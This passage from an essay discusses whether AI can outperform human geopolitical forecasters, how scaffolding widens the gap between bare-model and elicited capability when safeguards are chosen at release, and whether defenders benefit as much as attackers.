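Astral Codex Ten quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as predicting that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when those humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They believe that most of the remaining error comes from chance and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy.

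In terms of the Brier score, they claim that the unavoidable part, *p*(1 − *p*), makes up nearly all of a good team's score. If so, the safety margin has an upper limit, so an evaluator couldn't keep adding 0.9 points a month forever, and the last row of the table would already be doubtful.

The results so far fit their prediction. The best AI systems have matched top forecasters, but comparisons with the Pros and superforecasters show no clear lead. Weather forecasting is a precedent for a hard limit, since atmospheric chaos makes forecasts essentially random beyond about 15 days.

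But nobody knows where the limit lies for politics. According to Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were evidently far from the limit, though earlier observers might have thought they were close to it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the answer should become fairly clear within a year and decisive within two, as AI systems either pull ahead or level off.

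Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their prediction rules out only superhuman accuracy. An actor could still get expert-level forecasts quickly, cheaply and in large numbers. The prediction is a good reason to doubt stories about an AI that foresees every move, but a weaker reason to ignore the difference between a mediocre bare model and an elaborate system that performs at the human level.

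### The next plain model

If scaffolding is worth about nine months of model progress, plain models will soon match today's elaborate systems. The gap may therefore not be worth worrying about, since it would close without any intervention.

The gap matters partly because developers decide on safeguards when they release a model. If they rely on the bare-model score, and the danger threshold lies between that score and what a determined actor could obtain, safeguards arrive nine months late. An open-weight release can't be undone. The gap also reopens if the new model can be scaffolded too, although it may shrink as models learn to do more of what scaffolding does for them.

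The objection does limit how much the gap matters, because the gap changes when a capability becomes available but probably has little effect on whether it ever does. Evaluators can build an elaborate system on today's model to see roughly what next year's plain model will do, which is more informative than extrapolating a trend.

### Defenders gain too

Accurate forecasts would also help the people trying to prevent harm. The Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* argues that forecasting systems could improve decisions and public discussion and help people anticipate severe risks. A central bank could use one to look for signs of a coming crisis, and a foreign ministry could use one to estimate whether a neighbour is about to invade.

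On Kalshi, the easy profits disappeared once other traders had similar systems. A manipulator who relies on predicting other traders would lose their advantage in the same way if those traders were using equally good forecasts.

The balance between attackers and defenders is less even in politics, because an attacker can ask directly about a plan they already know, while a defender first has to think of the right question. Large institutions may also be slow to listen. Astral Codex Ten is pessimistic about this because people regularly repeat claims that a quick check with an AI would correct. The EU Code treats the balance between offence and defence as a possible source of risk in its own right, so evaluators have to judge it case by case.

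Defenders also need to measure elicited performance when deciding whether to use AI forecasting themselves. A ministry that gives up on AI forecasting because a bare model scored poorly would be making the same mistake as an evaluator who declares the model harmless on the basis of that score.
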